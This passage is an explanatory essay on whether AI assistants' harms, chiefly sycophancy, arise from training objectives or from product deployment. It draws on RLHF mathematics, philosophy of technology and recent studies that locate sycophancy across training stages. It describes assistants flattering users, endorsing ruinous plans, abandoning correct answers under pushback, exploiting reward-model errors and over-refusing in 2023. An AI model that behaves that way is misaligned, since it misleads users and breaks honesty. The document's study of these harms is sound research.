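# Which harms of AI assistants come from the training objective and which from deployment

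## How an assistant is trained and turned into a product

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that answers requests made in ordinary language. Many assistants also act on requests, for example by searching the web or by writing and running code. Each is built on a large language model, a neural network that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. A company turns the model into a product by adding instructions that the user does not see, a memory of past conversations, an app and a price. Critics blame assistants for stating falsehoods, flattering their users, repeating prejudice and fostering dependence. They disagree about how much of this comes from the model's training and how much from the product.

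Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he will sell his house to open a restaurant in a town where two have just closed. The chatbot calls the plan courageous and offers to draft his resignation letter. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to endorse whatever the user believes or does. It could come from training, if the people who rated answers preferred encouraging ones. It could also come from the product, if the company instructed the model to stay upbeat or the app stored the man's remark last week that he hates negativity. Or the product may have worsened a mild tendency from training. The remedy depends on the cause, since a company can rewrite an instruction in an evening but has to retrain the model to change a trained tendency.

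### From text to assistant

The making of an assistant begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, written θ, so that the tokens that actually follow become more probable. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set it out, pretraining minimizes the quantity

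$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log p_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t})\Big]$$

Here *s* is a text from the corpus *D*, $s_t$ is its token at position *t*, $s_{<t}$ is everything before that token, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. This quantity is usually called cross-entropy. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of one half, that token adds 0.69 to the sum; if it gave one in a hundred, the token adds 4.6. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies with which continuations occur in the corpus. The formula has no term for truth or for the reader's good, so they affect the result only as far as they affect what people wrote.

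Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example. When prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, named George W. Bush, then continued with mentions of the governor of Florida and an executive order, along with scraps of web-page data. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages of training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

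Supervised fine-tuning produces much of that change. Developers train the model on example conversations with the same cross-entropy loss, but count only the tokens of the answer, so the model learns to produce replies rather than predict users' questions. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model that set the pattern for ChatGPT, used roughly 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them written by other language models, so a new assistant may be imitating older assistants as much as people.

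Example answers are expensive, and some qualities are hard to demonstrate in a single correct reply. Tone is one. Judges find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so developers collect comparisons and train a reward model, which predicts which answer a judge would prefer. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a hidden score *r*(*x*, *y*) and makes the chance of preferring one answer over another depend only on the gap between their scores:

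$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Training sets the scores to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the gaps matter, because adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction.

Liu and colleagues illustrate preference data with a question asking who is president of South Africa. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, mentioned that political positions change and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the longer answer. The data does not record why, and the reason might have been accuracy, caution, length or courtesy. The reward model has to learn from many such pairs which features raters prefer. The basic formula also assumes that all raters share one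 scale of quality, although they differ in expertise, attention and values.

Preference optimization then makes the model more likely to give answers that judges prefer. In its standard form it maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The symbol π stands for the model in training, viewed as a set of probabilities over answers. The first term is the average reward of its answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and positive when they differ. β sets the strength of the penalty. According to Lambert, the reference is most often the model after supervised fine-tuning, and sometimes a later checkpoint, though short accounts often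 describe it as the base model. The penalty is included because the reward model only approximates what people want. Without some restraint, training finds answers that score well because of the reward model's errors, such as long, confident, unhelpful replies.

The formula has an exact solution, which makes the division of labour between the stages easier to see:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

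The best possible model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. Suppose the reference model gives the would-be restaurateur an admiring reply and a sceptical one equally often. If the admiring reply scores one point higher, it becomes 2.7 times as likely as the sceptical one when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1. An answer with zero probability under the reference model would stay at zero whatever its reward, so preference optimization shifts weight among answers that earlier stages made possible. But nearly every answer starts with some small probability, and a weak penalty allows large shifts. Some developers use direct preference optimization, which aims at the same solution by training the model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model.

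For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the judge with a program that checks whether the answer is correct or the code passes its tests. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the formula for this kind of reinforcement learning, which is again expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, but the reward is now either 1 or 0. No such checker exists for tasks like giving restaurant advice, so developers increasingly have another model mark the answers using a written marking scheme. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) classes this practice as "semi-verifiable" because the marking partly depends on taste.

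Real pipelines are more complicated than this sequence. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that made reinforcement learning on checkable tasks famous, went through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on its own best outputs, and then more reinforcement learning, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that companies also keep updating their comparisons and reward models after releasing a product. Frontier models now also go through a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) calls this stage midtraining and uses it to prepare models for work as agents.

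Even the pretraining objective can vary. The small model in Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) spent the first 95% of its pretraining learning to match the probabilities of a larger Meta model, Muse Spark, and the last 5% training with cross-entropy on the text itself. Meta later fine-tuned the small model on Muse Spark's outputs, leaving out those that revealed which model had written them so that the small model would not take on the larger one's identity. An assistant's habits can therefore come from another assistant's training.

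### From model to product

Deployment covers everything a company decides about how a trained model is used. The company can change each decision below without retraining the model. The right-hand column lists possibilities for the restaurant case, not findings.

| Decision | What the company settles | Possible effect on the restaurant conversation |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts | "Be encouraging" tilts the reply towards praise |
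| Memory | What carries over from earlier conversations | A stored note that the man dislikes criticism softens the reply |
| Voice and persona | Name, tone, character, spoken voice | Praise in a friend's voice carries more weight |
| Session length | Time limits, pauses, invitations to continue | A long evening of talk leaves no gap for second thoughts |
| Audience | Who may use the product, and for what | A tool for bank customers might ask for figures first |
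| Pricing | Free use, subscription, payment per task | A subscription gives the company a reason to keep him content |
| Advertising | Whether advertisements appear, and whose | A lender's offer appears beside the reply |
| Measures of success | Daily active users, renewals, ratings | A team with a target for daily users has little reason to make replies harsher |

Some of these choices visibly alter what a model does. In 2023 users mocked chatbots that refused to explain how to "kill" a computer process, and many blamed too much preference optimization. Lambert argues that deployment settings such as the system prompt also contributed to these refusals. Modern products add separate filters that can stop a request before it reaches the main model. The evidence about memory is weaker. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports some cases in which memory made sycophancy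 worse, but no evidence that it does so broadly.

Several items in the table also have a counterpart in training. A company can request a persona in the system prompt, or train one into the model so that it persists without being requested. *Muse Glimmer 30B* has a setting for how long the model reasons before it answers, and the setting needs both training and a system prompt to have much effect. Meta trained the model to work at different levels of effort, and whoever runs it picks a level with one line in the system prompt.

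More than one company may make these decisions. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for language models, distinguishes the providers who supply a model from the integrators who build software on it and the deployers who place that software in a workplace or service. Providers keep changing system prompts and safety layers after release, and deployers change the documents and prompts given to the model, so the system may have changed a week after an inspector examines it.

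### Three meanings of "the objective"

People who trace a harm to "the objective" may have any of three things in mind, and the evidence they need differs accordingly.

The narrowest is the mathematical form, which is cross-entropy or expected reward minus a penalty. Training minimizes or maximizes this quantity, and the word "objective" properly refers to it. The form does not determine most of an assistant's behaviour. If two companies run the same preference optimization on the same starting model, but one collects its comparisons from experienced loan officers and the other from people who want cheering up, their assistants will give the man with the restaurant very different replies.

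The two companies differ in their training signal, the data or feedback that gives the form its content. In pretraining, the signal is the corpus. Later it is the example answers, the judges' choices, the results of automatic checks or users' clicks on a thumbs-up button. Companies usually mix several signals. OpenAI describes combining signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its published rules and liked by users, and it says that their relative weights shape the resulting behaviour. People at the company choose those weights rather than deriving them from a theorem.

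Developers also use tests to choose which model to release. They train many candidates and keep those that do best on benchmarks, in expert trials and in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. These tests shape models even if the training objective doesn't include them, because developers don't release candidates that do badly and they adjust the next training run to improve the results.

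An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model in April 2025 shows why the separation is useful. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the mathematical form of the objective changed. The standard evaluations and A/B tests gave good results before release. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. It began to withdraw the update three days later.

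In that history, OpenAI used thumbs-up clicks both as a training signal and as a measure in its A/B tests. A release test that uses the same measure as training is unlikely to reveal a fault in that measure. A company may also report such a figure to its managers as a sign of commercial success, in which case the same number is used in both training and deployment.

### What counts as a harm

The harms in dispute are setbacks to people's interests that result from an assistant's answers or from how people use it. These interests include money, health, true beliefs, fair treatment and the ability to manage without the assistant. A user can approve of an answer and still be harmed by it, as the man with the restaurant would be if he clicked thumbs-up on advice that led him to lose his house a year later.

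An assistant can also harm people who never use it. When a user loses his home, his children lose it too, and an assistant that screens job applications can wrong an applicant who does not know it exists. Other harms appear only in aggregate. If an assistant makes millions of people slightly more confident in what they already believed, public debate may get worse even though few of them suffer an identifiable loss. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that most evaluations test only the model and can miss effects that arise between people and assistants or across a society.

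Chaturvedi and colleagues use a wider list of harms that includes the energy consumed by training, the working conditions of data labelers, and deliberate misuse by fraudsters and propagandists. These are serious, but the dispute over training and deployment concerns a narrower set of cases, in which someone uses an assistant for an ordinary purpose, the assistant works as its makers built it, and that person or others are left worse off.

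## What "inherent" and "contingent" mean in the philosophy of technology

When an AI assistant harms someone while working as designed, critics often conclude that the harm comes from the technology itself and that no company could remove it. Defenders reply that a better product would not cause it. People have had the same argument about factories, nuclear power and farm machinery, and philosophers of technology have spent more than forty years working out what each side would have to show. Much of their work starts from *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, a 1980 essay by the political theorist Langdon Winner.

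Winner asked whether a machine can favour some arrangements of power and authority over others, whatever its users intend. He thought that many machines do so because of how people chose to design them, and that a different design would have had different effects. But he argued that a few technologies, however they are designed, require a society that adopts them to accept a particular form of authority.

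### The tomato harvester and the atom bomb

Winner's fullest example of a design that could have been different is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. The machine cuts the plants, shakes off the fruit and, in later models, sorts it electronically. Researchers bred tomatoes tough enough to survive the shaking, but they were less tasty. The harvester saved about five to seven dollars a ton over hand picking, but it cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, even though the harvest grew. By the late 1970s mechanization had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

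As far as Winner knew, nobody had planned this. He blamed a long-standing pattern in which public agricultural colleges did research that suited big business. He also stressed that details mattered, since adding electronic sorters changed the harvester's effects on wealth and power in California farming. He therefore considered it a flexible technology, meaning that one can easily imagine a similar device with very different consequences.

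The atom bomb is Winner's example of an inherently political technology. Because it is so lethal, its owners have to keep it under a rigid chain of command, closed to anything that might make its use unpredictable. He held that this is true under every kind of government, and that democracies have to work to stop the same habits of command from spreading into the rest of public life.

Calling a harm inherent implies that only the decision to adopt the technology matters. The bomb is an example, since nearly everything depends on whether a country has one at all. If a harm is contingent, the technology's features are also worth arguing about. A society that has decided to use the harvester, for instance, can still debate how large the machine should be and what it should cost.

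### What it means for a technology to require something

Some people who call a technology inherently political mean that it requires certain social conditions, while others mean only that it is strongly compatible with them. Winner quotes a critic of nuclear power who held that nobody could run it without an elite of scientists, industrialists and soldiers. Advocates of solar energy made the weaker claim that it suits a democratic society because local people can understand and manage small installations. A dictatorship that used solar power would not disprove this claim.

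Winner also separated conditions internal to a technical system from conditions external to it. Friedrich Engels argued in 1872 that a cotton mill needs obedient workers, because the steam engine sets the hours for everyone. He was talking about life inside the mill and treated its meaning for wider society as a separate matter. The solar advocates were talking about politics outside the power system. Claims about AI assistants can likewise be internal, such as the claim that a company needs a flow of users' ratings to improve its assistant, or external, such as the claim that users stop asking their friends for advice.

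Winner used "requires" to mean practical necessity, as in "a car requires wheels." A car without wheels is not a logical contradiction, but nobody could drive it. Logical necessity is stricter and holds by definition or proof. Practical necessities can change with what people know how to build and what they will tolerate.

The business historian Alfred Chandler, for instance, argued that nineteenth-century railways needed a hierarchy of salaried managers because the traditional family firm could not coordinate trains over long distances. Others pointed to worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia and assembly teams in Swedish car factories as signs that complicated production could manage with less hierarchy. Winner left the dispute open. He thought evidence alone could not settle it, because someone also has to judge which steps are really necessary and weigh them against other goods, such as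 the workers' right to a say in their factory. He also noticed that an appeal to practical necessity can quickly end a discussion. Anyone who asks for more democracy at a railway can expect to be told that a railway cannot be run that way, and companies that cite competition make the same type of appeal.

Winner was writing about authority and explicitly set aside jobs, pollution and cancers, so applying his distinctions to flattery or false beliefs extends them beyond his subject. His logic still applies, because asking whether a technology requires a particular harm has the same form as asking whether it requires a hierarchy. But his examples are not evidence about AI assistants.

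### Lock-in

A technology can be flexible in principle but very hard to change in practice, a condition usually called lock-in. Winner observed that people have by far the most freedom of choice when they first introduce a technology. Equipment, investment and habit then fix the early decisions in place until the original flexibility is practically gone. He compared such decisions to the founding laws of a state, which bind people for generations.

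Winner's essay describes a contingent harm that became expensive to remove. For most of the twentieth century, disabled people in the United States could not use many ordinary buses, buildings and pavements. Winner attributed this more to long neglect than to anyone's intention. The exclusion was contingent because nothing about a bus, for example, requires steps at the door. In the 1970s disabled people organized and drew public attention to the problem, and designers and builders then remade a whole range of objects. By then, the remedy meant rebuilding things that would have cost far less to build properly in the first place.

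A locked-in harm is therefore still contingent, but expensive to remove. It deserves its own category because calling it inherent wrongly suggests that nobody can remove it, while "a mere design choice" makes removal sound quick. For example, an assistant's encouraging tone might become locked in if millions of customers came to expect it and a company's income came to depend on them.

Lock-in can also lead people from one commitment to the next by making each new step look unavoidable. Winner discussed proposals to use plutonium as reactor fuel. More plutonium would increase the chance that terrorists steal some, which would strengthen the case for background checks, wiretaps and informers. The legal scholar Russell Ayres warned that after a theft, the case for searching the whole country would be overwhelming. Winner conceded that nothing is required in an absolute sense in a world that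 people make and maintain.

### Neutral tools, social products or a force of its own

A common objection to Winner is that technologies are neutral and only people do good or harm with them. The best-known version is the American gun lobby's slogan that people, not guns, kill people. Pitt (2014) gives a serious defence of this view in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"*. For him, to hold a value is to endorse a preferred state of affairs in a way that motivates action. He argues that if a bridge contained a value, we should be able to find it there, but we see only brick, stone and pavement. The same bridge can also serve people with opposite aims. This view usefully keeps attention on the people who order, build and use a technology, but developers can also use it to disclaim responsibility for what they release.

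Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, answers that a list of physical properties leaves out what makes something an artifact. A hammer is for driving nails, so hammers can be good or bad, and weighing one does not show which it is. Historians can discover an artifact's purpose from its designers' plans, and sociologists can discover it by studying how people use the artifact. Anyone can investigate and condemn the purpose of city benches with spikes that stop homeless people from lying down. Heyndels adds that an artifact can go against a value such as fairness even when nobody meant it to, and cites an HP camera that in 2009 followed a white woman's face but not a black man's.

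Heyndels seems to have the stronger argument, but the question of harm does not depend on which of them is right. Even if Pitt is right that no artifact contains a value, a petrol engine still produces carbon monoxide, whatever values its owner endorses. Pitt's argument is about where values are, so it cannot show that every harm comes from how people use a tool.

Sociologists raised a different objection, that Winner gave the machine itself too much weight. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, had proposed treating technologies, like scientific facts, as social constructs. They use the history of the bicycle to show how social groups can understand the same device in different ways, which they call interpretative flexibility, and how a "closure mechanism" ends the disagreement, after which one version comes to seem natural. They also took a rule of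 symmetry from the sociology of science, which requires sociologists to explain accepted and rejected beliefs by the same kinds of causes, without appealing to the truth of the accepted ones. Applied to machines, the rule means that "it worked better" cannot explain why a design succeeded, because the groups involved may have disagreed about what working meant. This matters for claims about inherent harm because they always assume some standard of what works.

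Winner agreed that social forces shape technology, but he disliked the suggestion that a machine needs no further study once a scholar has found the powerful people behind it. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, recount a second complaint, from 1993. Winner wrote that the constructivists had opened the black box of technology and found it "remarkably hollow", because they would neither judge the systems they described nor ask what those systems did to human life.

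An older tradition regards technology as a force with its own logic. The German philosopher Martin Heidegger held that modern technology is above all a way of seeing everything as a stock of resources to draw on at will. The French thinker Jacques Ellul described a technical order that expands on its own toward greater efficiency. If they are right, replacing a flattering chatbot with a blunt one changes little, because people will still treat advice as something to be had on demand. This possibility deserves to be taken seriously because researchers usually look for a design's harms by comparing it with another design, which cannot reveal an effect that both share.

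The tradition's weakness is that its account is the same for every technology. Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher who has written at length on Heidegger, objects that it forces a general picture onto particular cases and so hides the many ways people use things. He and Dana Belu described the result as an incurable disease that somehow has a cure.

Feenberg's own position is closer to what Winner wrote about the harvester. *On Guns and other Devices* contrasts the idea that tools are neutral with the idea that technologies affect values and ways of life, and notes that a society where guns circulate freely differs from one with strict controls. Feenberg holds that designs encode the choices of those who had the power to make them, and that other people could choose differently. The historian David Noble, whose work Winner cites, found a clear case of this in two kinds of automated machine tool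 with similar basic parts. One kind played back the recorded movements of a skilled machinist, while the other followed a program that somebody else could write in an office, and the choice between them affected the balance of power between workers and managers. Feenberg's view is a good reason to look for the choices behind a harmful design, but it is possible that no available choice would have avoided the harm.

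### The story of the low bridges

Winner's essay is best known for a story about bridges. Robert Moses, who directed the building of New York's parks and highways for decades, built about two hundred low overpasses across Long Island's parkways. Some left only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too little for buses, which were twelve feet tall. Winner relied on Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, in which Caro wrote that Moses wanted to keep poor and black people, who depended on buses, away from his park at Jones Beach.

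The sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced the story to two conversations that Caro had decades after the event, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with a regional planner. Joerges also noted that American parkways routinely excluded buses and trucks, so Moses could hardly have admitted buses even if he had wanted to. Black families could also reach the Long Island beaches by railway or by the island's dense network of ordinary roads.

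Later measurements supported part of the story. Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell University, had long doubted it, and he collected measurements for *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)* (2017). According to the Washington Post, he compared twenty original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with twenty on other parkways of the period. Moses's were substantially lower, and Campanella concluded that Caro's engineer had been right.

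These measurements support the claim about what Moses intended, but they do not answer Joerges's point about the effects. While the ban was in force, the low bridges kept out only buses that the rules already excluded. They would have mattered if someone had repealed the ban, because a legislature can change a rule much faster than it can raise two hundred bridges. If Moses did what Caro said, he used the bridges to make a revocable restriction hard to reverse, which makes them a better example of lock-in than of an effect inherent in bridges.

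In *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999), a reply to his critics, Joerges explained that his case did not rest on Moses's motives. He doubted that any artifact has power through its material form, and attributed that power to what people with authority say about things and their use. This account fits the parkways well but the bomb badly, because a blast kills people whether or not anyone had the authority to set it off. Heyndels argues that a merely possible example is enough to refute the claim that artifacts can never embody values, so the philosophical point holds even if the history is wrong. Showing that a particular product is doing harm now, however, requires evidence about that product.

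### Technologies that keep changing

Longo and Coeckelbergh find another limit to the example. Moses's bridges could sort travellers for decades because they did not change. The algorithms that choose what people see on TikTok or Instagram keep adjusting to what users do, so there is no finished design to inspect as Campanella inspected the bridges. Longo and Coeckelbergh conclude that such systems have politics in a different way and that Winner's analysis of artifacts cannot be applied to them without changes. They grant that platforms also have stable parts, such as moderation policies and the basic features of the interface.

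Longo and Coeckelbergh base part of their concern on the philosopher Hannah Arendt's idea that durable things give people a common world, much as a table both joins and separates those who sit around it. In their interpretation, a feed that differs for every user and changes by the hour gives people much less in common to look at and argue about. They support this with other scholars' work on platforms but do not measure the effects.

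An AI assistant's model usually stays fixed between updates, but the product around it can change from day to day, so a claim about what "ChatGPT" does needs a date. The process of adjustment may also be a source of harm. If a company keeps changing an assistant in whatever direction its users reward, flattery might return repeatedly even though no single version had to contain it.

### The definitions

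An inherent harm is one that every working version of a technology, under a stated description of it, would cause. A contingent harm is one that some workable version, under the same description, would not cause. Let *D* be the description, *W* the standard for what counts as working, and *V*(*D*, *W*) the set of all versions that people could actually build and that satisfy both. Then, for a harm *h*:

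$$h \text{ is inherent} \iff \text{every } v \in V(D,W) \text{ causes } h$$

$$h \text{ is contingent} \iff \text{some } v \in V(D,W) \text{ does not cause } h$$

The definitions assume that at least one version works. If none did, every harm would count as inherent because there would be no working version to check.

The two claims need different evidence. A single working version without the harm refutes the claim that the harm is inherent. Many harmful versions do not prove that claim, because their designers may all have overlooked the same alternative. Proof requires a general argument, such as a theorem or a law of chemistry, that also covers versions nobody has built yet. Showing that a harm is contingent requires a harmless version that people can build and that works, not just one they can imagine.

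Whether a harm is inherent depends on how the technology is described. Exhaust is inherent in petrol cars, since burning petrol produces it, but contingent in cars in general, since electric cars work without it. The answer also depends on what counts as a working car. If a car only has to carry four people across town, electric cars have long qualified. If it has to travel 500 kilometres and refuel in five minutes, no electric car on sale in 1995 would have qualified, and exhaust would have been practically necessary for any car that did.

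Calling a harm inherent also requires stating exactly what the harm is. Every petrol car emits some exhaust, but a catalytic converter removes much of the poison, so a minimum can be inherent while the rest is contingent. The circumstances need to be stated too. Winner pointed out that a ship may need a captain and an obedient crew at sea but only a caretaker when it is out of service at the dock. In a town with forty filling stations and no chargers, exhaust is very hard to avoid, even though cars don't have to produce it.

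Adding a detail to the description, or raising the standard for what counts as working, can only rule versions out. Either step can therefore turn a contingent harm into an inherent one, but not the reverse. A critic can cheat by describing a chatbot as "software built to keep people talking no matter what", showing that such software must do harm, and then drawing a conclusion about chatbots in general. A defender can cheat by describing it so loosely, as "software that answers questions", that some harmless program nobody would want to use always qualifies, which makes the harm look contingent.

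The table applies the definitions to the man who wanted to sell his house and open a restaurant, and to the flattery he received.

| Description | What counts as working | Is flattery inherent? |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | It predicts text well | No. It can do this with no user to flatter, for example by estimating how likely a given sentence is |
| Preference-trained assistant | It gives answers that its judges prefer | Only if every group of judges that a company could recruit rewards flattery. Loan officers who reliably prefer a frank answer would provide a counterexample |
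| Commercial chatbot | People use it, and it earns enough to keep running | Only if no frank version could earn enough. A bank that paid for frank advice to its borrowers would provide a counterexample |

Whether flattery is inherent in a preference-trained assistant depends on its human judges, so researchers can study the question by changing who does the judging. For a commercial chatbot, the answer depends on customers, competitors and the law. If courts made companies pay for reckless financial advice, a flattering chatbot might become the unprofitable one, even if nobody had retrained the model.

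## How to trace a harm to training or to deployment

Researchers cannot tell from a transcript of the restaurant conversation why the chatbot called the plan courageous, because a trained habit of flattery and an instruction to stay upbeat could produce the same words. They have to compare the share of conversations that end in harm, over many conversations, while changing only the training or only the product. Running the same model in two products measures the effect of the product, and running two differently trained models in the same product measures the effect of the training. Where neither experiment is possible, researchers can compare developers or study models that were not built for profit, but this evidence is weaker.

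### Keep the model and change the product

Anyone with access to a model can send it the same thousand requests for advice twice, once with the instruction "be encouraging" and once without. If flattery rises from 10% to 60% of replies, the instruction caused the rise, since nothing else differed. A company can similarly test the effect of memory, voice or price by giving different versions of its product to different users.

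The result holds only for that model, because another model might barely react to the instruction. It also doesn't explain the original 10%. And a change that removes a harm does not show where the harm came from. Phenylketonuria, for example, is an inherited disorder, even though doctors treat it with a special diet. Similarly, a system prompt that stops a model from flattering people may be suppressing a habit it learned in training.

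Outsiders often cannot see a commercial product's hidden instructions, and the company may replace the model between runs without telling them.

### Keep the product and compare training stages

A few developers publish versions of their models from each stage of training, so researchers can ask every version the same questions. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small models this way: OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, and SmolLM3 from Hugging Face. They measured how often each version dropped a correct answer when the user objected, sided with the user's opinions, and protected the self-image of people who asked for advice. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference optimization. Preference optimization raised the score in only four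 of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. These results count against the common explanation that models learn to flatter mainly because raters like agreement.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies agreement with the user, and measured how strongly each dataset triggered it. In the preference data, the preferred answers triggered it more than the rejected ones, as the usual explanation predicts. But the fine-tuning data was about as sycophantic on average, and the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. These measurements show what the models were exposed to, which suggests but does not prove that a given dataset caused the behaviour.

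Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied the same OLMo 3 model but concluded that sycophantic agreement emerges during preference optimization. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that much of the disagreement arises because researchers measure different behaviours under one name.

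Yao and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of models from five families. In one experiment, the prompt contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model already gave weight to such claims and ranked their sources much as the models trained from it did, with a professor above a stranger who is usually wrong. In another experiment, the user replied to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers. The released assistants abandoned more than half of the correct answers in which they had little confidence, and Llama 3.1's assistant abandoned nearly all of them. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments would blame either pretraining or what came after it, depending on which one they ran.

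Even a plain count of changed answers can mislead. Yao and colleagues define a model's lead as the logarithm of the probability it gives its own answer minus the logarithm of the probability it gives the option the user names. The answer changes to that option only if the user's claim removes the whole lead:

$$\text{flip} \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{push} \ge \log p_0(\text{own answer}) - \log p_0(\text{named option})$$

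Here $p_0$ is the model's probability before it sees the claim, and the push is how much the claim shrinks the lead. Suppose one model gives the right answer 60% and a wrong option 20%, a lead of 1.1, while another gives them 98% and 1%, a lead of 4.6. A push of 2 changes the first model's answer but not the second's, although the user's claim had the same weight in both. In the models that Yao and colleagues tested, training after pretraining made the typical lead two to twenty times as large. This training can therefore seem to reduce sycophancy when it has only made the model more certain.

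Comparisons with base models are also difficult because a base model often does not behave like an assistant. Some of the base models' replies in Yang and colleagues' study were malformed, and Yao and colleagues had to leave OLMo 2's base model out of the conversation experiment because it stopped answering with a letter. The training stages also differ in what they change. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the cross-entropy loss of pretraining, so a harm that first appears there probably comes from the example answers. Preference optimization changes both the mathematical form of the objective and the training signal, so a harm's appearance at that stage does not show which change produced it.

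### Compare developers who use the same type of objective

Preference optimization alone does not seem to determine how sycophantic an assistant becomes. Yao and colleagues found large differences between assistants from different developers. They took the correct answers each model held most firmly and had the user reply by naming another option. OLMo 2's assistant switched every time, Llama 3.1's nearly every time, and Qwen2.5's only about a quarter of the time. All three had gone through supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. When the user objected without naming another option, preference optimization made Tülu 3 give in less often and OLMo 2 more often, although the same institute trained both.

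This is good evidence that the form of the objective does not determine the amount of harm. It does not show what causes the differences in harm, because the developers also used different base models, example answers and comparisons. Yao and colleagues say their study cannot show which part of a recipe produces which behaviour.

Similarities between different developers' assistants are harder to interpret. If every assistant on the market flattered its users equally, the training objective might be the cause, but developers also copy one another's methods, train on one another's outputs and compete for the same customers. Ten similar assistants may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

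### Look for the harm where nobody is selling anything

A developer evidently does not need a commercial motive to produce a model that agrees with people. Yang and colleagues found that the final versions of two models from a nonprofit, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, both sided with the user's opinion 93.5% of the time, on a test where 50% would be neutral. Critics often attribute flattery to the wish to keep customers, but that would not explain these results.

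The conclusion is less secure than it looks, because a nonprofit's assistant could have inherited its flattery from a company's model, where the company's motives may have produced it. Tülu 3 starts from a base model made by Meta, and much of the fine-tuning data in Yang and colleagues' study came from frontier models that had gone through preference optimization. Blank and colleagues showed how a trait could pass from one model to another. They trained 15 models on pairs of answers in which one teacher model wrote the preferred answer and another wrote the rejected one. The more sycophantic the teacher behind the preferred answers was relative to the other teacher, the more sycophantic the student became.

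A harm that occurs without the motive may still be worse with it. A company might strengthen a mild habit of flattery that any developer would have produced, because flattery helps sales. Detecting this requires comparing how much the assistants of otherwise similar developers flatter users.

### Causes that interact have no unique shares

People who accept that both causes matter often ask what percentage of a harm is due to each, and sometimes this question has an answer. In *Apportioning causal responsibility* (2010), an essay dating from 1988, the philosopher Elliott Sober begins with a particle that gravity and electricity both accelerate. Newton's law gives the gravitational force and Coulomb's law the electrical force, so a physicist can calculate each contribution separately and add them.

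The geneticist Richard Lewontin (2006; first published 1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, explained when we can't divide an outcome among its causes. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. If one mixes the mortar while the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks would be an absurd way to measure their contributions. Lewontin held that the same is true of any single outcome of interacting causes, such as a person's height, which depends on both genes and environment.

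An invented example shows what happens with an assistant. Suppose that a certain kind of training makes a model inclined to flatter, that a system prompt says "be encouraging", and that researchers measure how often users come to harm:

| | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Without the training | 5% | 5% |
| With the training | 10% | 60% |

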